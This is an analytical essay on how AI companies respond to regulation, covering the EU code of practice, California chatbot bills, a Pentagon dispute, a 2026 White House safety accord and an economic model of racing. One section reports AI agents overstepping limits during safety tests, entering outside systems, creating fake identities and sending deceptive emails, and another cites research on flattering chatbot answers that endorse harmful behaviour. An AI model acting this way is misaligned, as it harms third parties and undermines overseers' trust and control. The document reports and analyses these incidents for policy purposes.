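The providers also opposed a duty to share tools and best practices for assessing risk, citing intellectual property and competition. Of their objections to procedures, this one comes closest to defending a selling point, because a company that has developed a better way to find dangerous behaviour would help rivals catch up by sharing it. Sharing training methods, which the providers wanted to keep secret, would also help rivals catch up.

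The paper also contains some evidence that companies accept rules on catastrophic risks more readily than rules on everyday behaviour. The providers welcomed the removal of misinformation from the list of risks they would have to assess, and wanted large-scale discrimination removed too. They argued that discrimination is hard to measure in the model itself because it depends on how customers use the model. This is partly true, but developers can test whether changing only the name on a job application changes how a model judges it.

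The final code, published in July 2025, had separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all three. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the copyright chapter.

xAI's choice is a good example of a company accepting common procedures for catastrophic risk and little else. Meta's refusal is harder to interpret. Meta had released its main models with open weights, which makes some of the duties hard to meet, but it also had a long-running dispute with European regulators over other products. Its stated reasons fit fear of liability and dislike of outside control equally well.

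### Chatbots and children

California has the fullest record of how companies respond to rules on chatbots' treatment of users. In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, defined broadly enough to include many general-purpose assistants. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. They must also tell minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. An early version required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement after the industry objected.

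Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the same day. The original version would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). The final version would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of having sexually explicit interactions with them. Lobbyists for OpenAI and major technology trade groups opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. StateScoop reported that TechNet objected to the broad definition of a companion chatbot and to the cost of annual reports.

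The words "foreseeably capable" gave companies a strong reason to object, whatever they thought about children's safety. A model's answers vary, so its maker can make harmful ones very rare but can hardly promise they will never occur. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm in one of every ten million conversations with minors, a service with 50 million such conversations a month would do so about five times a month. Newsom gave a similar reason for the veto, saying the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products (Newsday, 2025).

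The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, suspected a commercial motive. Sam Altman had announced OpenAI's plan for erotica less than 24 hours after the veto. *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), from her office, presented this as proof that AI companies put profits before children's lives.

AB 1064 covered minors and wouldn't have banned erotica for adults, although the timing looks bad. The bill would have made that product riskier to sell, because OpenAI's age-estimation system sometimes mistakes minors for adults. OpenAI may therefore have been protecting a planned selling point, avoiding lawsuits, or both, and the public record doesn't show which.

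Bauer-Kahan's ally Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. The two merged their proposals in January 2026 but dropped the combined measure after other child safety groups objected to its content and to the use of a ballot. The legislature took up many of the same ideas in SB 1119. The table compares a June draft of that bill, as described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), with the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI launched on 18 August.

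| June draft of SB 1119 | ChatGPT for Teens |
|---|---|
| The chatbot must not claim to be human or sentient | OpenAI's rules for users under 18 forbid these claims |
| The operator must alert a linked parent to a serious risk | Parents receive notifications in high-risk situations |
| The operator must offer parental controls | Parents can manage key settings |
| No notifications during certain hours | Quiet hours and study hours |
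| One hour per conversation and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits | Break reminders |
| No memory of earlier conversations, unless a parent agrees | Memory is part of the product |

In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) strongly supported the final bill and described its own product as an example of the protections. By then, OpenAI would have had to change little to meet most of these requirements, while a rival without a teenage version would have had more work to do. The time limits also affect companies unequally. A two-hour daily limit wouldn't affect a teenager who uses ChatGPT for 30 minutes of homework, but it would cut a third of the time that a teenager spends on a companion app for three hours a day.

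Memory was the main difference between the June draft and OpenAI's product. It can also be a selling point, because a chatbot that knows a user's projects and preferences is harder to replace. In OpenAI's public statement, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) welcomed legislators' efforts to preserve "responsible uses" of memory and argued that it helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns across conversations. That is plausible, since a teenager may reveal a problem gradually, but the argument also gives OpenAI a respectable reason to defend a feature that keeps customers.

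Legislators amended the bill on 28 August, the date of OpenAI's letter, and one change narrowed families' right to sue. Politico reported that Altman had tried to speak to Newsom that week. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids' AI Chatbot Safety* reported that a person familiar with the matter denied the two had spoken directly, and that it was unclear whether Altman had influenced the amendments. OpenAI's support may have depended on the amendments, but nothing in the public record proves it.

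Newsom signed the bill on 10 September. It requires time limits for minors, mental health resources, and alerts to parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

Trade groups had been much less enthusiastic than OpenAI. TechNet called the draft's time limits and default settings a "one-size-fits-all approach" and said rules for companion apps were a poor fit for a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. It also objected to the audits and to overlapping rights to sue. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said audits and annual risk assessments would be disproportionately expensive for small companies.

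The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce also opposed a ban on "excessively sycophantic" answers to children. The draft defined sycophancy as telling users what they want to hear mainly to keep them engaged, and called it excessive when it was likely to undermine a user's judgement. The coalition said this was too subjective to apply and asked for a list of forbidden conduct instead. The complaint has merit, because companies would have to guess when encouragement becomes flattery.

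But flattery can be profitable. The committee cited a study by Stanford computer scientists in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers. People who received flattering answers trusted the AI more and wanted to use it again. A company could therefore lose some users by complying, whatever reason it gives for objecting. The coalition's joint letter can't show how much this mattered to each member.

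A proposed federal law, the GUARD Act, would go further and ban AI companions for minors. It would threaten companion apps much more than OpenAI, which already forbids romantic roleplay with teenagers. Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services, stopped minors from having open-ended chats in November 2025 while facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. Like OpenAI with erotica, it now has less to lose from a ban and might gain if its competitors had to comply too.

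In December 2025, China proposed rules that would require human-like AI services to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to intervene if they showed signs of dependence. Chinese companies seldom publicly criticise rules like these or the one on car door handles, but they often help write technical standards. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary standard on the security of generative AI, and Alibaba helped with a binding one on labelling AI-generated content. Their participation doesn't show whether they wanted the rules or hoped to soften them.

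### Sexual images and political neutrality

Large companies have supported some rules against sexual images made without the subject's consent. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images, including those made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Google, Meta, Microsoft and X were among its supporters. In 2024, OpenAI named deepfakes as a suitable subject for state law.

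These companies gave up little by supporting the Take It Down Act, because few of them wanted to advertise the ability to make such images. The Act also mainly concerns what platforms do after someone complains. A rule requiring every image model to refuse such requests would better test the argument about selling points, especially for xAI, which had marketed Grok's looser limits. X's support for the Act is therefore weak evidence of how xAI would respond to that rule.

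The federal government has also used its purchasing to influence how models talk about politics. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order doesn't apply to models sold to the public, but a company might prefer to train one model for everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of their models' political balance that autumn, and neither openly fought the order.

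If political style is a selling point, the order should have worried xAI most, because Musk had promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots and the order pushed rivals in the same direction. There is no sign that xAI objected. It may have expected to meet the standard more easily than its rivals, and government customers were only a small part of its market. Companies also had good reason not to criticise a president whose government they wanted to sell to, so their silence is poor evidence of what they thought.

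### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded that its AI suppliers allow their models to be used for any lawful purpose. This would have replaced each company's own limits on military work with the same terms for all. Anthropic, which had a defense contract worth up to $200 million, refused to drop two of its limits, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons (those that choose and attack targets without human involvement).

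On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The label could have lost Anthropic business with defence contractors as well as with the government. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the defence department the same day and said that it included similar limits. Anthropic sued in March.

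Anthropic was resisting uniform behaviour when it refused, but protecting a selling point only partly explains why. The company argued that current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. Those reasons, and a wish to keep control over its own product, explain the refusal better than revenue does. Refusing strengthened Anthropic's reputation, and its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart soon afterwards. But the company could not have counted on that, and it risked losing far more than one contract.

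The defence department had an argument too, because elected governments decide how armed forces may act, and officials may reasonably object if a supplier can forbid a lawful operation. Anthropic's limits would have mattered less if the law had already banned the uses it feared.

### What companies asked for in 2026

At a meeting of the G7 group of large democracies in June 2026, AI executives asked governments for common standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would work with other democracies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter", according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Brookings, a think tank that receives donations from Google and Meta, called the proposal self-serving but worth accepting if governments made the standards enforceable.

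Brookings also argued that companies would prefer the standards to cover only technical matters, not "behavioral" ones. "Behavioral" here refers to how companies act, such as whether they give rivals fair access to computing power, not how models treat users. A fair-access rule would threaten a large company's market position much more directly than a shared safety test would.

Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each compared their preferred form of oversight to an existing body. The table follows Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

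| | Existing body | Proposed form of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation | A federal agency that could block a model's release from the start |
| Hassabis | FINRA, which the securities industry funds to police its own brokers | An industry-funded body under federal supervision, with voluntary reviews that could later become compulsory |
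| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites | An international forum led by the United States that would certify companies and countries, with access to models and markets as a reward |

All three wanted independent testing of the most advanced models, but they differed mainly over who could stop a release. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law did not let the evaluator block a model, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In September OpenAI asked Congress for more, including incident reports, monitoring for models that act against their developers' intentions, and compulsory "alignment-evaluation gates" before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. If the company itself decides whether a model has passed such a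 gate, the requirement is much weaker than Amodei's proposal.

OpenAI also announced its support for four California bills, including SB 1119 and bills on independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors and safeguards against biological threats. Internazionale's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that Newsom signed the bills on assessments and auditors. In Europe, Google DeepMind and Anthropic pressed for industry-led standards, arguing that these could prevent a "race to the bottom", according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026).

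These requests have little to do with protecting a selling point, since the companies wanted their competitors to do the same things. A better explanation is that they feared differing laws, as they openly said. A company that expects regulation anyway also gains by helping to design it. Genuine concern about catastrophe could explain the requests too. Amodei's is the hardest to dismiss as self-interest, because the agency he asked for could block Anthropic's own models.

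### Open-weight models and regulatory capture

Critics offer the more cynical explanation that large AI companies want rules their competitors can't afford to follow. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated certification process, while startups do not.

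The evidence on whether AI companies seek rules that burden startups is mixed. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Illinois's audit rule exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic wanted the state to be able to raise SB 1047's thresholds so that the law covered fewer models, and Lehane's 2025 letter asked California to exempt small developers. A company trying to burden startups would have asked for lower thresholds and fewer exemptions. But exemptions can change, and a startup that succeeds will eventually grow too large to qualify for them.

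The charge is more serious for open-weight models, because some of their developers are large companies that compete directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both warned policymakers about the dangers of powerful open-weight models. Amodei argued that once a model's weights are public, its developer can't withdraw it, update its safeguards or stop someone from misusing it. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said that stricter scrutiny of these models could amount to regulatory capture.

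Amodei's technical point is correct, regardless of Anthropic's commercial interest. Supporters of open weights argue that no single company controls who can use the model, and that researchers can study and modify it more freely. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

How a rule affects competition depends on what it requires. An open-weight developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, just as OpenAI can. But it can't comply with a law that requires developers to monitor every user or withdraw a model after an incident. Such a law would help OpenAI and Anthropic far more than a shared testing requirement would, so their support for it would be stronger evidence of regulatory capture.

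OpenAI's position is too vague to judge in this way. It has released an open-weight model, and a spokesperson said advances in Chinese models "are not an argument against openness". The company wants a national framework but has not explained how open models would fit into it. Anthropic releases no comparable models, so it has less to lose from restrictions on them.

### Procedures, behaviour and lawsuits

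AI companies have accepted rules that standardise their procedures somewhat more readily than rules that standardise how their AI behaves, at least since 2025. But legal risk could explain the difference, because the rules on behaviour often made it easier for injured users to sue. The table sorts four California bills by what they would standardise and how much legal risk they created. The sorting is rough, since SB 1119 still lets families sue in some cases.

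| | Less legal risk | More legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Common procedures | SB 53: Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI and Meta took no public position; TechNet opposed it | SB 1047: OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic gave cautious support |
| Common behaviour | SB 1119 after its last amendments: OpenAI supported it | AB 1064: OpenAI's lobbyists and TechNet opposed it |

Legal risk predicts OpenAI's position on these four bills better than whether a bill concerns procedures or behaviour. OpenAI opposed both bills in the right-hand column, although one concerned procedures and the other behaviour. In the left-hand column, it supported the bill on behaviour more openly than the one on procedures. Four bills are too few to be conclusive, especially since public opinion and OpenAI's products changed between 2024 and 2026.

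A company's existing practice is also a good guide to which rules it will support. Anthropic asked for a law requiring the kind of safety plan it already had, and OpenAI supported rules for teenagers ten days after launching a product that followed many of them. Both companies resisted terms that went further, such as state control over a safety plan's contents or a ban on a chatbot that might ever give a harmful answer.

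None of these disputes clearly shows a large AI company fighting a rule mainly to keep a selling point. The disputes over memory, flattery and erotica come closest, but the companies had legal or practical objections in each case. OpenAI's support for SB 1119 is a poor guide to how companion app companies would respond, because a limit on emotional attachment restricts only one feature of ChatGPT but most of what a companion app sells.

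## What has moved AI companies towards common rules

By December 2026 six large AI companies had promised the White House they would hire outside auditors and adopt minimum standards for their safety controls. The promises should make their procedures more alike, but each company still decides how its models treat users. They therefore gave up very little of what they sell, which helps explain why they agreed without a law requiring it.

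### Agents that broke into other people's systems

An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision. During 2026, agents from several companies entered computer systems without permission, mostly during safety tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports four cases that Anthropic disclosed and similar incidents at Meta and OpenAI. In July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while testing one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). The institute had given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, but it had not expected them to attack real targets.

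No company would advertise this behaviour, and most of the victims weren't customers of the company involved. The incidents could still reduce every company's sales, because a business that reads about one agent breaking into a system may hesitate to trust any agent with its passwords. Common controls could protect demand for all agents, so the argument's third premise, that nothing makes up for what a rule takes away, is weak here.

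State legislators had begun work on audit and safety bills before most of the incidents became public, so the incidents can't be the main reason for those laws. In Congress, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill of more than 250 pages in early June. The accounting firm EY (2026) reports that it included compulsory outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The Trump administration preferred voluntary arrangements.

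### A voluntary review with unpublished rules

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI companies to give the government early access to their most capable models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the administration wanted to improve the country's cyber defences because new models had become better at finding weaknesses in software. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says Trump had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May but withdrew it over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. The signed version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, which Politico called a victory for the industry.

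The length of a review matters because AI companies compete partly on who releases a better model first. If a company is two months ahead of its rivals, a 30-day review uses up half its lead. A 90-day review would let the rivals release first, unless they had the same review. A voluntary review therefore puts the companies that take part at a disadvantage, which a compulsory one would avoid by delaying everyone equally.

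On 4 August officials presented the details to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, who agreed to them. The administration did not plan to publish the framework. Nolan pieced together the main points from people familiar with it and from press reports:

- It covers closed models (those whose trained parameters the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing said the framework did not clearly define either condition.
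- Companies can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, in nearly finished form.
- Officials from several agencies do the review. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, and the tests used for that decision may be classified.
- During the review, the company's own employees would have limited access to the model.

The last point could be the most useful for safety, because companies often use a new model internally before releasing it. Few earlier proposals had dealt with that period.

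Smaller developers and those with open-weight models complained that the largest companies were shaping the rules in private. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the review, and developers disagreed about whether that helped them. Their models would avoid the delay, but customers might prefer a rival's model because the government had approved it. In that case the safety review would create a new selling point that only closed models could have.

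Others objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Keeping some tests secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass a test it knew in advance, and a published test for cyberattacks might help attackers. Neither reason applies to the definition of a covered model or the list of organisations that get early access to one.

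### What the companies signed in September

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The text fills one page and commits each company to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and its alignment (whether it does what its developers intend), in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
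2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people.

The Accord's only clause about a model's conduct is in the first layer. Companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as printed in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The Accord has no rules for how models behave towards users. It doesn't cover refusals, flattery, sexual content, political answers or the treatment of children, the subjects on which companies' models differ most visibly.

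Even the clause on hacking could affect a selling point if companies interpreted it strictly. Customers want an agent that finds a way around obstacles, and an agent that stops at every access restriction finishes fewer tasks. But the Accord doesn't define "unintended" or set a test, so each company can decide how cautious its agents should be.

The outside audit has a similar weakness. The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If one company's controls aimed to stop 99% of unauthorised actions and another's aimed to stop 90%, both could pass, although the second would let through ten times as many. Financial audits are easier to compare because companies have to follow common accounting standards. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they could still adopt more uniform ones.

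Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties. An AI bill stalled in the Senate that day. The vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). The signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn the four layers into law, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

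The companies described the Accord partly as a way to win customers' confidence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the Accord was only "a start". On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. This gave OpenAI in particular good reason to be seen accepting outside checks.

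On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates, which the original text had lacked. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them as follows.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
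| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have the independent board committee meet |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House's phrase "minimum internal standards". The word "internal" suggests that each company may write its own standards. If so, the Accord will give six companies the same kinds of team, auditor and committee, but their models could still differ.

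No Chinese developer and no maker of companion apps has signed the Accord, which also limits what it can standardise. A rule on emotional attachment, for example, would affect companion apps most.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Before the Accord, AI companies' main common practice was to publish their own safety policies. Twelve companies did so after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed the policies on 65 criteria, note that new laws increasingly rely on these policies to hold companies to account. It therefore matters how easily a company can loosen its policy.

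Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its own safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

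Anthropic had a weaker clause of this kind and went further in February 2026, when it revised its safety policy. The law firm Cravath (2026) described the change in a newsletter as a "caveat" to the policy. Earlier versions committed the company to stop training a model if it couldn't make the model safe enough. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

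In these clauses, AI companies come closest to admitting that safety measures can put them at a competitive disadvantage. But the disadvantage they describe is falling behind rivals, which is different from losing a selling point. A company that fears falling behind should welcome a rule that also binds its rivals.

The clauses also create a risk, because each company judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable and has a commercial reason to conclude that they aren't. If several companies have such clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to relax their requirements. A joint promise avoids this problem if every important competitor signs and keeps it, as the carmakers did with automatic braking.

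### How much the Accord could slow a race

In November 2026 the economist Li Gan published *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models this competition and applies the model to the Accord. In the model, three companies each divide their computing power between research that makes AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. It covers the period from AI that automates the engineering of machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The company that reaches the end of this period first is more likely to win a commercial prize. Faster research shortens the period, which leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe, and a catastrophe at one company destroys the value of all three.

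Gan calculated how much safety a month's delay must buy before a racing company will accept it. Danger in the model adds up over time, and a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. The company accepts another month if that lowers the total by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate (how much less a company values the same profit a month later), *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, Gan's values for the other terms are 0.0025, 0.075 and 0.5, which gives 0.0825. If one rule set the pace for all three, they would accept the month for a reduction of only 0.0025. Nobody would lose ground to a rival, and the rule would take account of the danger each company poses to the others.

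| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race, with 5% of computing power for safety | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| All three race, with 25% for safety | 75% | About 16 months | 54% |
| One company nearly stops and the others race | 35% at the others | About 20 months at the others | 57% |
| One pace for all, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
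| One pace for all, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The second row shows what the Accord might achieve if its audits led companies to do five times as much safety work. The risk falls considerably, although the companies offset part of the gain by speeding up. Gan concluded that the Accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. That conclusion follows almost directly from how Gan built the model, so the possible reduction in risk is the more useful result.

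The third row is relevant to Anthropic's argument about pausing alone. In the model, a lone pause still cuts the risk by 18 percentage points, about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. But by Gan's formulas, the pausing company's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%. Few companies would accept that without some assurance about their rivals.

Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them illustrative. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The lowest-risk row means nearly halting capability research for almost six years, which governments would be unlikely to impose. Revenue from customers doesn't affect the companies' choices in the model, so the model can't show whether a company would lose users under a standard for AI behaviour.

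### Which older methods exist for AI

Ratings changed the car industry because testers crashed the cars themselves and buyers could see the result. Most AI ratings assess the company rather than its products. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives companies letter grades, and none scored above C+ in 2025. Stelling and colleagues also assessed companies' written policies. A company can improve such a grade by publishing a better document, without necessarily changing its models.

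The AILuminate benchmark, launched in December 2024 by the industry consortium MLCommons, comes closer to a crash test. It tests a model with thousands of prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm, and grades it on the share of its answers that are unsafe. But the benchmark doesn't penalise needless refusals, so a model that refused everything would do very well. That is a serious flaw for buyers, who dislike refusals and need different amounts of caution. Publishing two scores, one for unsafe answers and one for refusals of harmless requests, would be more useful.

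Neither rating seems to have affected sales the way Europe's first crash tests affected sales of the Rover 100. Someone choosing a chatbot rarely sees a safety grade, and business customers often choose a model for its coding ability or its price. The ratings therefore give companies only a weak incentive, although a large buyer could strengthen it by requiring a minimum score.

The federal government is the obvious buyer to push AI companies towards common rules, because its purchases helped to spread safety features in cars. So far it has used its contracts to require political neutrality and to press Anthropic to drop limits on military use. Government purchasing is powerful, but nobody has used it to require safer treatment of users.

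Insurance is an even weaker influence on AI companies. Car insurers campaigned for airbags, but in late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, which would leave them little reason to reduce its risks. Some specialist policies do cover losses from a chatbot's mistakes, and they may become more important as insurers learn how often such losses occur. For now, an insurer would struggle to calculate a discount for a safer model.

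Lawsuits probably influence how companies treat users more than any of these. OpenAI and Character.AI both restricted their products for teenagers while families were suing them over deaths. Fear of liability can make companies behave more alike without any agreement, because each looks for precautions that a court would accept. But lawsuits begin only after someone has been harmed, and they do little about harm that is hard to trace to one conversation, such as gradual dependence on a chatbot.

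The threat of a law helped produce the carmakers' and motorcycle makers' agreements. In the earlier example of two firms that promise to hold back, a firm keeps its promise only if it thinks the chance that breaking it would lead to a law is more than two in three. A president who tells companies to police themselves makes a federal law seem an unlikely response to a breach. State laws remain a credible threat, and companies' requests for one national standard suggest that they take it seriously.

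Companies also share some safety methods. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. Such cooperation takes few resources, and it helps most with dangers that no company wants to be known for. Companies are less willing to share a method that gives them an advantage, as the dispute over Europe's code of practice showed.

A binding national minimum standard worked on carmakers, and it is the measure most clearly missing for the behaviour of AI models. Without one, a company that gives up a profitable but harmful feature can't be sure that its rivals will do the same.

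### Antitrust limits on agreements between companies

Companies could try to fill that gap with an agreement among themselves, but competition law limits what they can agree on. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally coordinating to slow AI development in a way that could harm paying subscribers. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the filing eight days before the White House ceremony. The Accord avoids the most sensitive subject, the pace of development.

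AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so they could slow down together. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both more safety rules and an exemption. A company could sincerely make both requests, since it may want a law but prefer an agreement to having neither. Ferguson's suspicion is still reasonable, because an agreement to slow down would also protect the leading companies from one another.

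The case for allowing more coordination is that competition may be dangerous. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns of a race to the bottom in which companies sacrifice safety for the next product. American courts have been unsympathetic to this kind of argument. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because it amounted to saying that competition was unreasonable.

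In 1969 the US Justice Department accused carmakers of using an agreement to share pollution-control technology to delay its installation. They settled the case without admitting this. Sharing safety research can be sensible, but it becomes harmful if the companies also agree that none of them will get ahead of the others.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. One expert noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department would challenge a planned agreement. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

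The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A shared test for biological dangers would be fairly easy to defend because it takes nothing useful from customers. A court would demand a much better justification for an agreement to delay new models, which customers want. The risk would also vary among agreements on how chatbots treat users. If every company promised to refuse to make sexual images of children, no court would regard that as a loss to competition. But a joint promise to end erotic fiction for adults, or to limit a chatbot's memory, would remove a choice that some customers pay for. If legislators required the same limits, companies could follow them without making an agreement with their competitors.
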